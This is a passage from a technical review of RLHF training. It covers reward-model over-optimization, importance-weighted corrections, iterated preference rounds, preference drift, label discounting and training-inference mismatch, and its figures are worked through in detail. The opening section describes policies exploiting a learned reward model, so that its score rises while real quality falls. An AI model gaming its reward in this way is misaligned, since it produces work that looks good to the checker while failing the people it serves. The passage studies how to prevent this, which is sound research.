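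Researchers call it over-optimization when the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. Ackermann and colleagues show that this can happen even with unlimited data from the original policy if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. In that case, the reward model that best fits the old answers is generally not the one that best fits the new answers.

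Their remedy needs no new labels. It retrains the reward model on the old pairs, each with the importance weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the compared answers and $\pi$ is the current one. Retraining after every update would be too slow, so the program does it at intervals. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this beat standard PPO training, DPO and WPO.

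In the length example, suppose 5% of the old pairs compare long answers, and the current policy would produce such pairs 90% of the time. The pairs of long answers get a weight of 18 and the others about 0.11. The weighted share of labels favouring the longer answer falls from 72.5% to 30%, so the reward model gives shorter answers higher scores. But 1,000 pairs then have an effective sample size of only about 62, because 90% of the weight falls on 50 of them.

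The formula also assumes that people's preferences have stayed the same, so it can't correct for changes in them. The full ratio contains the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, once for the old data and once for the new, and the two cancel only if they are equal.

### Collecting comparisons in rounds

Many developers instead collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model, train the policy again and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds. In place of human judges, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on these labels had 70 or 160 million.

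In the first round, quality as scored by the simulated judge collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. Later rounds prevented the collapse, but the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining the rounds' data: using only the latest comparisons, pooling all of them, and drawing a sample from every round that was no larger than one round's data. Pooling worked best, but by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the others, so its advantage may have come from its size rather than from including older data. The equal-sized sample is a fairer test of whether older data helps, and it did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. The simulated judge also never changed its preferences, so old labels could not become wrong.

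Averaging the reward models from different rounds would take less compute than retraining on all the data. Neither averaging their scores nor their parameters matched retraining for the smaller reward models, but averaging scores came close for the larger ones by the fourth round.

A better reward model doesn't necessarily undo what a policy learned from a worse one, so the policy's starting point mattered too. The most reliable choice was to start each round from the original fine-tuned model, before any reward training. Policies that continued from the previous round kept their faults. After over-optimizing again in the second round, they didn't recover, and their average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward model had newer data. Policies that started each round partway between the previous round's starting and final parameters improved steadily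 on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

Restarting discards useful learning along with the faults. Wolf and colleagues suggest that starting partway could catch up over more rounds, especially with larger reward models.

### Llama 2 and the lost rhymes

A developer can also favour recent data too strongly, as Meta did with its 2023 chat model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), people compared answers in weekly batches, making more than 1.4 million comparisons in total. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons of the latest models' answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on.

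Meta then generated several answers to each prompt with the latest policy, used the reward model to select the best one, and trained the next version on the selected answers. Up to the third version, Meta selected answers only from the round just before. The models kept improving overall, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines of poetry.

For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier rounds. The paper reports that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but it gives no figures, and Meta had noticed the original loss by reading outputs rather than by measuring it. The paper doesn't establish what caused the loss. A model that loses some of a skill in one round may produce fewer good examples of it for the next, which would compound the loss. Adding older answers would counter this because they come from a policy that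 still had the skill.

Meta used recent answers but did not limit itself to recent human judgements. It kept training its reward models on older public preference datasets alongside its own comparisons. Meta saw no harm from this and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit.

For Llama 3, Meta again drew candidates from the latest policy, usually the best checkpoint from the previous round. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta sometimes used the best checkpoint for a particular capability instead, which could also protect a skill that the best overall model had partly lost.

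### Rescoring stored answers

Retraining a reward model also makes stored scores out of date. Suppose a buffer holds an answer that scored 0.9 when its group averaged 0.5, so its advantage was +0.4 before scaling. If the new reward model scores the answer 0.2 and the group still averages 0.5, the advantage should now be −0.3. Training on the stored score would reinforce an answer that the current reward model scores below average. An importance weight can't fix this because it depends only on how likely the policy is to write the answer.

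*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved the problem for simulated robots. The program learned a reward model from comparisons of short clips of robot behaviour and stored all past experience in a buffer. After every update of the reward model, it recalculated the rewards for everything in the buffer. This relabelling clearly improved performance in a test with a four-legged robot, averaged over ten runs. The full method, which also let the robot explore before receiving any feedback, needed 1,400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward in three movement tasks.

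The same procedure would take fairly little compute for language models. The program would run the reward model once on each stored answer, without generating new answers or collecting new human labels. It could recalculate advantages and replay priorities at the same time. The answers would still come from old policies, though, and the new scores would be only as good as the new reward model. A reward model trained solely on the latest comparisons might score the older answers inaccurately, which is another reason to pool data.

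Examples from 2025 or 2026 of language-model systems that do this are hard to find. Relabelling is seldom needed because the usual algorithms keep no buffer of scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, and the automatic checkers in most replay experiments score a given response the same way every time. Relabelling would matter more if developers combined long-lived buffers with reward models that they retrain during a run.

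### Have people's preferences changed?

People have become harder to please, but there is less evidence that they rank answers differently. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, keeping only votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who said that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among individual voters over time, so new voters can't explain all of the increase. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of prompts barely changed the trend.

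Among voters who chose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The Bradley-Terry model explains the difference. If two answers exceed a voter's standard by 1.5 and 0.5, and the standard rises by 2, both become unacceptable, but the gap between them is still 1 and the better one still wins 73% of the time. Preference pairs should therefore go out of date more slowly than ratings of single answers, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

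The flat trend is an average over many kinds of prompt. For instance, voters could have come to care more about accuracy and less about length without changing how often the stronger model won overall.

For ratings of single answers, the researchers propose keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation as a reference. To adjust each model's results, they estimated the month's shift in harshness from pairs that didn't involve that model, then subtracted it. This cut the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer who pools acceptability ratings from different years could make a similar adjustment.

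In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-recruited 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI models to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that their original statement still reflected their preferences, even though daily use of language models in the group had risen from 5% to 32%. Seeing their own words may have encouraged people to agree, and broad statements can stay the same while choices between particular answers change.

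Kirk and colleagues also tested old comparisons directly by training a Llama 3.1 model with DPO on the pooled 2023 ratings. In 2025, the participants picked its first response as the best of four 28.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the model before training. Much of the advantage disappeared after adjusting for length, because the trained model wrote longer answers. The old data still predicted what people would choose, but partly through a preference for longer answers.

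Old and new labels can disagree even when tastes haven't changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties and treat each label as an independent noisy draw, a label matches the person's usual choice about 80% of the time, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Only a disagreement rate above 32% would suggest drift, and with so few comparisons that threshold is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same difficulty for moral judgements, which can fluctuate even under stable conditions.

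People may also correct a judgement without changing their tastes. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) often revised their ratings after acting on a model's answer, especially for accuracy and relevance. The remedy is to ask people again later, because giving more weight to the newest labels would favour ratings made before people had tried the advice.

### Discounting old labels

If preferences really have changed, a developer can give old pairs less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2024) proposes non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $\gamma^{\text{age}}$. This resembles the fading replay priorities in FreshPER, except that age is the time since someone labeled the pair, not the number of policy updates.

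With $\gamma=0.95$, a pair from the latest time step has a weight of 1, a pair 14 steps old has 0.49, and a pair 45 steps old has 0.10. If a step is a week, a pair loses half its weight in about three months.

Suppose 70% of people preferred answer A for 80 steps, and then only 30% did for the latest 20. With equal numbers of labels per step, ordinary DPO would predict that A wins 62% of the time. With the discount, the latest 20 steps hold 65% of the total weight, and the prediction falls to 44%. The policy now favours the answer that most people currently prefer, but the old labels still keep the prediction for A well above 30%.

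If preferences haven't changed, the discount doesn't bias the result, since it ignores which answer won. The cost is extra noise. For 100 equally large time steps, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_{a=0}^{99}0.95^{a}\right)^2}{\sum_{a=0}^{99}0.95^{2a}}\approx38.5.$$

So 10,000 pairs are about as informative as 3,850, and the standard error is about 61% larger. A longer history hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 39 steps' worth of labels.

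This drawback didn't show up in the experiments, where NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO's accuracy on data without drift. But the 10,000 training pairs may have been more than enough, and with only 500 test pairs, a loss of a point or two would have been hard to detect. In a separate test on synthetic data, stronger discounts slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy for $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9.

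When preferences did change, NS-DPO could predict them much better than ordinary DPO. Son and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on data with simulated drift. In one set of tests, the labels moved gradually from survey opinions in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. When most labels reversed suddenly and late, the gap reached 20 percentage points.

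Some of those tests gave the method unusual help. For data that switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. Their theory likewise sets the discount from a known limit on how far preferences can move:

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}},$$

where $B_T$ is that limit, $d$ is the number of parameters in their simplified model and $T$ is the number of time steps. With no drift, $B_T=0$ and $\gamma=1$, so every pair keeps its full weight.

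A single discount also applies equally to every subject. If people labelled most of the poetry early on, NS-DPO would reduce its influence even if tastes in poetry hadn't changed, and the policy could lose skills much as Llama 2 did. A developer could first ask people to relabel a sample of old pairs from each subject. The developer could then discount only the subjects where the new labels differ from the old ones more often than people contradict their own labels when asked again a few days later.

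## How far can corrections remove these biases?

Training from a prioritized buffer requires two corrections. One adjusts for uneven sampling from the buffer, and the other, the policy ratio $\pi/\mu$, adjusts for answers that came from an older policy. Applying only one can leave the training data further from the intended mix than applying neither.

Suppose an old policy wrote 80% short answers and 20% long ones, while the current policy would write equal numbers of each. Priorities make the program draw each long answer three times as often as each short one. The table gives each style's share of the total effective weight.

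| Correction | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 43% |
| For the priorities only | 80% | 20% |
| For the old policy only | 25% | 75% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

Correcting only for the priorities restores the buffer's mix of answers, which still reflects the old policy. Correcting only for the old policy gives short answers a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and long ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Because the priorities have already tripled the ratio of long to short answers in the draws, these weights give long answers too much total weight.

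The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* likewise treats changed sampling and data from an older policy as separate problems. It describes POPO, a method that replaces groups of answers with identical rewards with prioritized groups from a buffer and corrects for the older policy that generated them. Correcting for the older policy does not remove the effect of the priorities. POPO matched methods that generate extra answers while using about 30% of their rollout budget.

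### Should the priorities change the goal?

With $N$ items in the buffer, full correction for the draw gives an expected update of

$$\sum_i P(i)\,\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\,g_i=\frac1N\sum_i g_i,$$

where $P(i)$ is item $i$'s chance of being drawn and $g_i$ its gradient. This is the expected update under even drawing. A team therefore has to decide whether it wants priorities to change the goal or only to reach the same goal faster.

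Full correction defeats the purpose when the aim is to reinforce rare solutions, so Yoo and colleagues left their sampling uncorrected. That choice is easiest to defend with a reliable checker, because the rare solutions it accepts are correct. With human labels or a learned reward model, uncorrected sampling would also reinforce many mistakes in the labels or scores.

Full correction also preserves one benefit of priorities, less noise. In a group with one correct answer in eight, the advantages are 2.65 for the correct answer and −0.38 for each of the others. If the answers' gradients differ in size only because of these advantages, and the mean squared size of a single answer's update is 1 under even drawing, it falls to 0.44 when the program draws in proportion to the size of the advantage and corrects fully. The average update is the same. A partial correction ($\beta$ below 1) leaves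 some of the bias.

Full correction can't bring back old answers, or prompts with identical rewards, that the program has already discarded.

### Why policy ratios fail on long answers

A whole answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so a log-ratio of 0.001 per token gives an answer ratio of $e^{1}\approx2.7$ over 1,000 tokens and $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ over 10,000.

Not every answer can gain weight like this, because the ratios must average 1 over the old policy's answers. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logarithm of such a product drifts in proportion to the number of tokens, while its random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The drift is downward when the ratios are exact, so most long answers get weights near zero and a few enormous weights keep the average at 1.

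The effective sample size measures the damage. Suppose each token's ratio has variance $v$ under the old policy, whatever text came before it. Its mean is 1, so its mean square is $1+v$, and the mean squares multiply over an answer of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=(1+v)^T,\qquad \text{ESS}\approx\frac{n}{(1+v)^T}$$

for $n$ answers. Li and Liu (2025) give a bound of the same form for the variance of the whole-answer correction. The table shows the share of the sample that remains effective.

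| Standard deviation of a token's ratio | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 3% | 91% | 41% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 37% | 0.005% | about 0% |

A batch's effective sample size can't fall below 1, so the smallest shares mean that one answer dominates the update. For small policy changes, $v$ grows roughly with the square of the drift, so doubling the drift has about the same effect as making every answer four times as long.

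Huang and colleagues observed this decline when training on mathematics answers generated up to ten updates earlier. The effective sample size collapsed first. The policy then moved abruptly away from the one that had generated the data, and accuracy fell.

### Token ratios and GSPO's ratio

GRPO's token ratios stay close to 1, and long answers as a group don't lose weight. But each ratio corrects only for the choice of its own token. The old policy still determines how often training reaches that point in an answer and how the answer continues. The remaining bias grows as the policies diverge over many tokens.

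*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes weighting each token by the product of all the ratios up to and including its own. The paper describes this as unbiased, with less variance than the whole-answer ratio. The weight corrects for the text before the token, but a reward for the whole answer also depends on later tokens, which still come from the old policy. The weight is therefore exact only if the advantage already reflects how the current policy would finish the answer.

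Methods that use a critic have the same problem. A critic trained on stale answers learns to predict how well the old policy would finish. Zhao and colleagues found that the critic's error was largest near the start of an answer, where the most text remained to be written. Their method corrects the critic's training targets with ratios from only a limited number of tokens, then passes on the reward the answer actually earned. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research with a search tool, it scored 9.8% higher in relative terms than the best method that corrected only the policy update.

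GSPO reduces the whole-answer ratio to a per-token average by taking its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose the current policy is twice as likely to write an answer as the old one was. The exact weight is 2, but GSPO's is 1.007 for a 100-token answer and 1.0007 for a 1,000-token one, so almost all of the bias from the old policy remains. GSPO's ratio is more useful for deciding which answers to clip. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* explains that without the root, answers of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

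GSPO also keeps the division by answer length, as the gradient in *HISPO* (2026) shows, and its clipping depends on length too. If token log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 3%, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3% over 100 tokens and 0.09% over 1,000. With the lower limit of 0.2% used by Liu, Yin and colleagues, clipping would remove about 30% of 100-token wrong answers and 5% of 1,000-token ones.

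### Truncation, rejection and clipping

Truncation caps a weight at some limit $c$. Rejection, also called masking, discards anything whose weight exceeds the limit. *Training inference mismatch*, a page in the documentation of the Swift training library, describes both options for single tokens and for whole answers.

Capping whole-answer weights at $c$ amounts to training on a distribution proportional to $\min(\pi,\,c\mu)$. The cap gives too little weight to the answers that the current policy has come to favour most strongly. Long answers are more likely to be among them, because their weights vary more. The table gives the average weight at each answer length, assuming that a token's ratio has a standard deviation of 3% and that the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed. Without the cap, every average would be 1.

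| Answer length | Capped at 2 | Capped at 8 | Rejected above 2 | Rejected above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

A correction meant to remove one bias introduces a length bias. It works much like dividing the loss by answer length, so its effect on average length also depends on which answers are correct.

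Some systems reject a whole answer if any token differs too much between the two policies. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that if each token has a probability $p$ of failing this test, an answer of $T$ tokens passes with probability $(1-p)^T$. With $p=0.0001$, 90% of 1,000-token answers pass but only 37% of 10,000-token ones. The paper also gives a version that tests a weighted average of the tokens' deviations, which makes it roughly neutral to length.

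Clipping in PPO and GRPO applies to each token separately, so long answers don't lose weight merely for having more tokens. It drops a token only once its probability has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. The remaining bias favours policies close to the reference policy used to measure that change. A token in a wrong answer that has become 50 times more likely has moved in the opposite direction and keeps a weight of 50, so some programs add a second limit.

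A smoother option is to shrink all the weights until the effective sample size reaches a chosen level, as *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) aims to do. For example, taking square roots turns a weight of 100 into 10. It also moves the target halfway back toward the old policy on a logarithmic scale, so it too reduces noise but loses accuracy.

### Buffers filled by several policies

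A replay buffer usually holds answers from many versions of the policy, which makes it possible to avoid some extreme weights. *Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) describes the balance heuristic, which divides an answer's probability under the current policy by its average probability under all the versions that filled the buffer.

Suppose two old versions supplied equally many answers, and one answer had a probability of 1% under the first version and 10% under the second. Its probability under the current policy is 10%. The ordinary ratio is 10 if the first version wrote the answer and 1 if the second did. The balance heuristic divides by the average of the two old probabilities, so the ratio is $0.10/0.055\approx1.8$ in either case. The estimate remains unbiased, but the program must calculate each stored answer's probability under every version,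 and the whole-answer ratios can still become extreme if all the versions are old.

If several versions of the model wrote parts of one answer, the ordinary correction still works as long as each token's ratio uses the version that wrote that token.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The survey distinguishes three claims that papers on efficient training often conflate. The strongest is that a method samples exactly from the intended policy, which speculative decoding can do. A process that uses less compute proposes several tokens, and the current policy checks them together, keeping only those consistent with what it would have sampled.

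Training can reuse old answers without importance weights by treating them as proposals and testing each token in turn against the current policy. But this saves only a limited amount of generation on long answers. If the old and current policies differ on 1% of their probability at each token, the standard test accepts an average of 99 tokens before the first rejection, whether the stored answer has 1,000 tokens or 10,000, and the current policy must write the rest. According to the survey, SPEC-RL, which reuses old answers in this way, reduces the mismatch but does not fully remove it.

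Other methods change the objective but estimate the new one without bias. Drawing prompts with known weights is one example. Stopping answers early is another, if the developer intends unfinished answers to count as failures. The survey also includes stale data corrected with importance weights. Those weights must be exact, so token ratios, caps and clipping generally don't qualify.

The weakest claim is that quality held up in the experiments. According to the survey, most results on filtering, selection and mismatched software are of this kind. These results are useful to someone training a similar model on similar problems.

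### When fresh answers are already off-policy

Even brand-new answers are slightly off-policy if the sampler, the software that generates them, calculates probabilities differently from the training software. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this mismatch from staleness by calculating each token's probability a third time, using the training software with the sampler's old parameters. If $q$ is the sampler's probability and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is this third one, then

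$$\log\frac{\pi}{q}=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{q}.$$

The first term comes from staleness and the second from software. In the reported runs, the software term stayed at about 0.02 per token when the sampler used 8-bit numbers. The staleness term grew roughly a hundredfold as training continued without updates to the sampler.

Averages can hide the worst mismatches. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that one token can trigger a collapse. In such cases, the sampler gave a token a probability above 0.4 and the training software gave it as little as 0.01, while their probabilities for the other tokens in the answer differed by around 0.001. Some corrections based on the whole answer failed here. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) therefore tested combining limits on single tokens with rejecting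 whole answers, because some answers have one large mismatch and others accumulate many small ones.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that differences between training and inference software shift a token's log-odds by an amount that depends little on the token's probability. A shift of 0.5 multiplies a probability of 1% by 1.64 but raises a probability of 99% by only 0.4%. A single cap on the ratio between training and inference probabilities therefore mainly affects unlikely tokens. The paper instead caps the shift, which allows larger ratios for unlikely tokens. On three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, this gave the best average accuracy of the methods tested.

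Li and Liu argue that token ratios are good enough when the mismatch comes only from policy updates that clipping keeps small. When software or changes in the active experts add a large mismatch, they recommend using truncated whole-answer ratios instead. Developers can also reduce the mismatch by making the two programs calculate more alike.

### Corrections compared on the same task

Li, Zhou and Lan compared corrections on the number puzzle Countdown, with answers of at most 377 tokens. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 40 steps, three times with each method. The low-precision sampler always had the latest parameters, and the stale sampler kept its initial ones throughout.

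One of the methods, score centering, subtracts from $\nabla\log\pi$ its average over the tokens the sampler might choose next. That average would be zero if the sampler matched the current policy. When they differ, without the correction, even an advantage shared by every token pushes the policy toward the sampler's distribution, or away from it if the advantage is negative. The table gives accuracy on test puzzles.

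| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Stale sampler | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Token ratios capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Capped ratios and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

The untrained model scored 8.2%, and training with an up-to-date, ordinary-precision sampler raised this to 46.5%. Score centering therefore removed the entire drop in score caused by low precision, but no combination came close to removing the drop caused by stale data. PPO's clipping scored 0% with the stale sampler because it measured change from the policy just before each batch, not from the much older policy that generated the answers.

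The researchers' method, DLC, clips the ratio of the current policy to the old one, centres the scores, and updates the sampler when the effective sample size, measured over tokens, drops below half. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a stale sampler, DLC averaged 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training on fresh answers and 0.5% for capped token ratios. Each DLC run updated its sampler only once in the 40 steps. Adding the same update rule to capped ratios raised their average to 36.6%. Much of the improvement therefore came from fresh answers.

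Huang and colleagues compared token ratios, whole-answer ratios and GSPO-style averages on grade-school mathematics, with answers up to 12 updates old. They tried truncation and rejection with limits of 2 and 8. Truncating whole-answer ratios at 8 worked best but only delayed the collapse. Rejecting whole answers discarded nearly all the data at both limits. The test was deliberately harsh, using hardware that also increased the software mismatch.

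VCPO keeps the truncation at 8 and reduces the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size. It also chooses a baseline that minimises noise. On competition mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a delay of up to 10 updates scored 71.6%, compared with 72.0% for synchronous training, and took 31% less GPU time to train. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth instead made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

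Taking smaller steps when the effective sample size is small makes noisy updates less dangerous but doesn't correct their direction, so truncation's bias against long answers remains. The rule may also add to this bias, because batches with longer answers will tend to have smaller effective sample sizes and so get smaller updates.

These comparisons mainly measured accuracy and stability. Liu, Yin and colleagues also measured length and found longer answers under LUSPO. But a better policy ratio can't explain the increase, because LUSPO keeps GSPO's ratio and removes only the division by length.

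Answer length also revealed failures that other measures missed. When Li, Zhou and Lan ran DLC without updating the sampler, two of the three larger models became less accurate than they were before training and wrote answers of about 26 tokens. The usual measure of drift looked normal because it used text from the old sampler. About 90% of the change in the models' own answers came from tokens that the initial model had given a probability below 0.1%. The old sampler almost never wrote those tokens, so reweighting its answers could not have corrected the problem.

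Other runs fail because answers grow too long instead of too short. In one run with capped ratios, the model kept writing until it reached the length limit, even though the run updated its sampler. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that a surge in average answer length gives early warning of instability from mismatched software. Lowering the learning rate when the surge began led to better peak performance than standard importance weighting. Monitoring only for longer answers would have missed the models whose answers shrank to 26 tokens.
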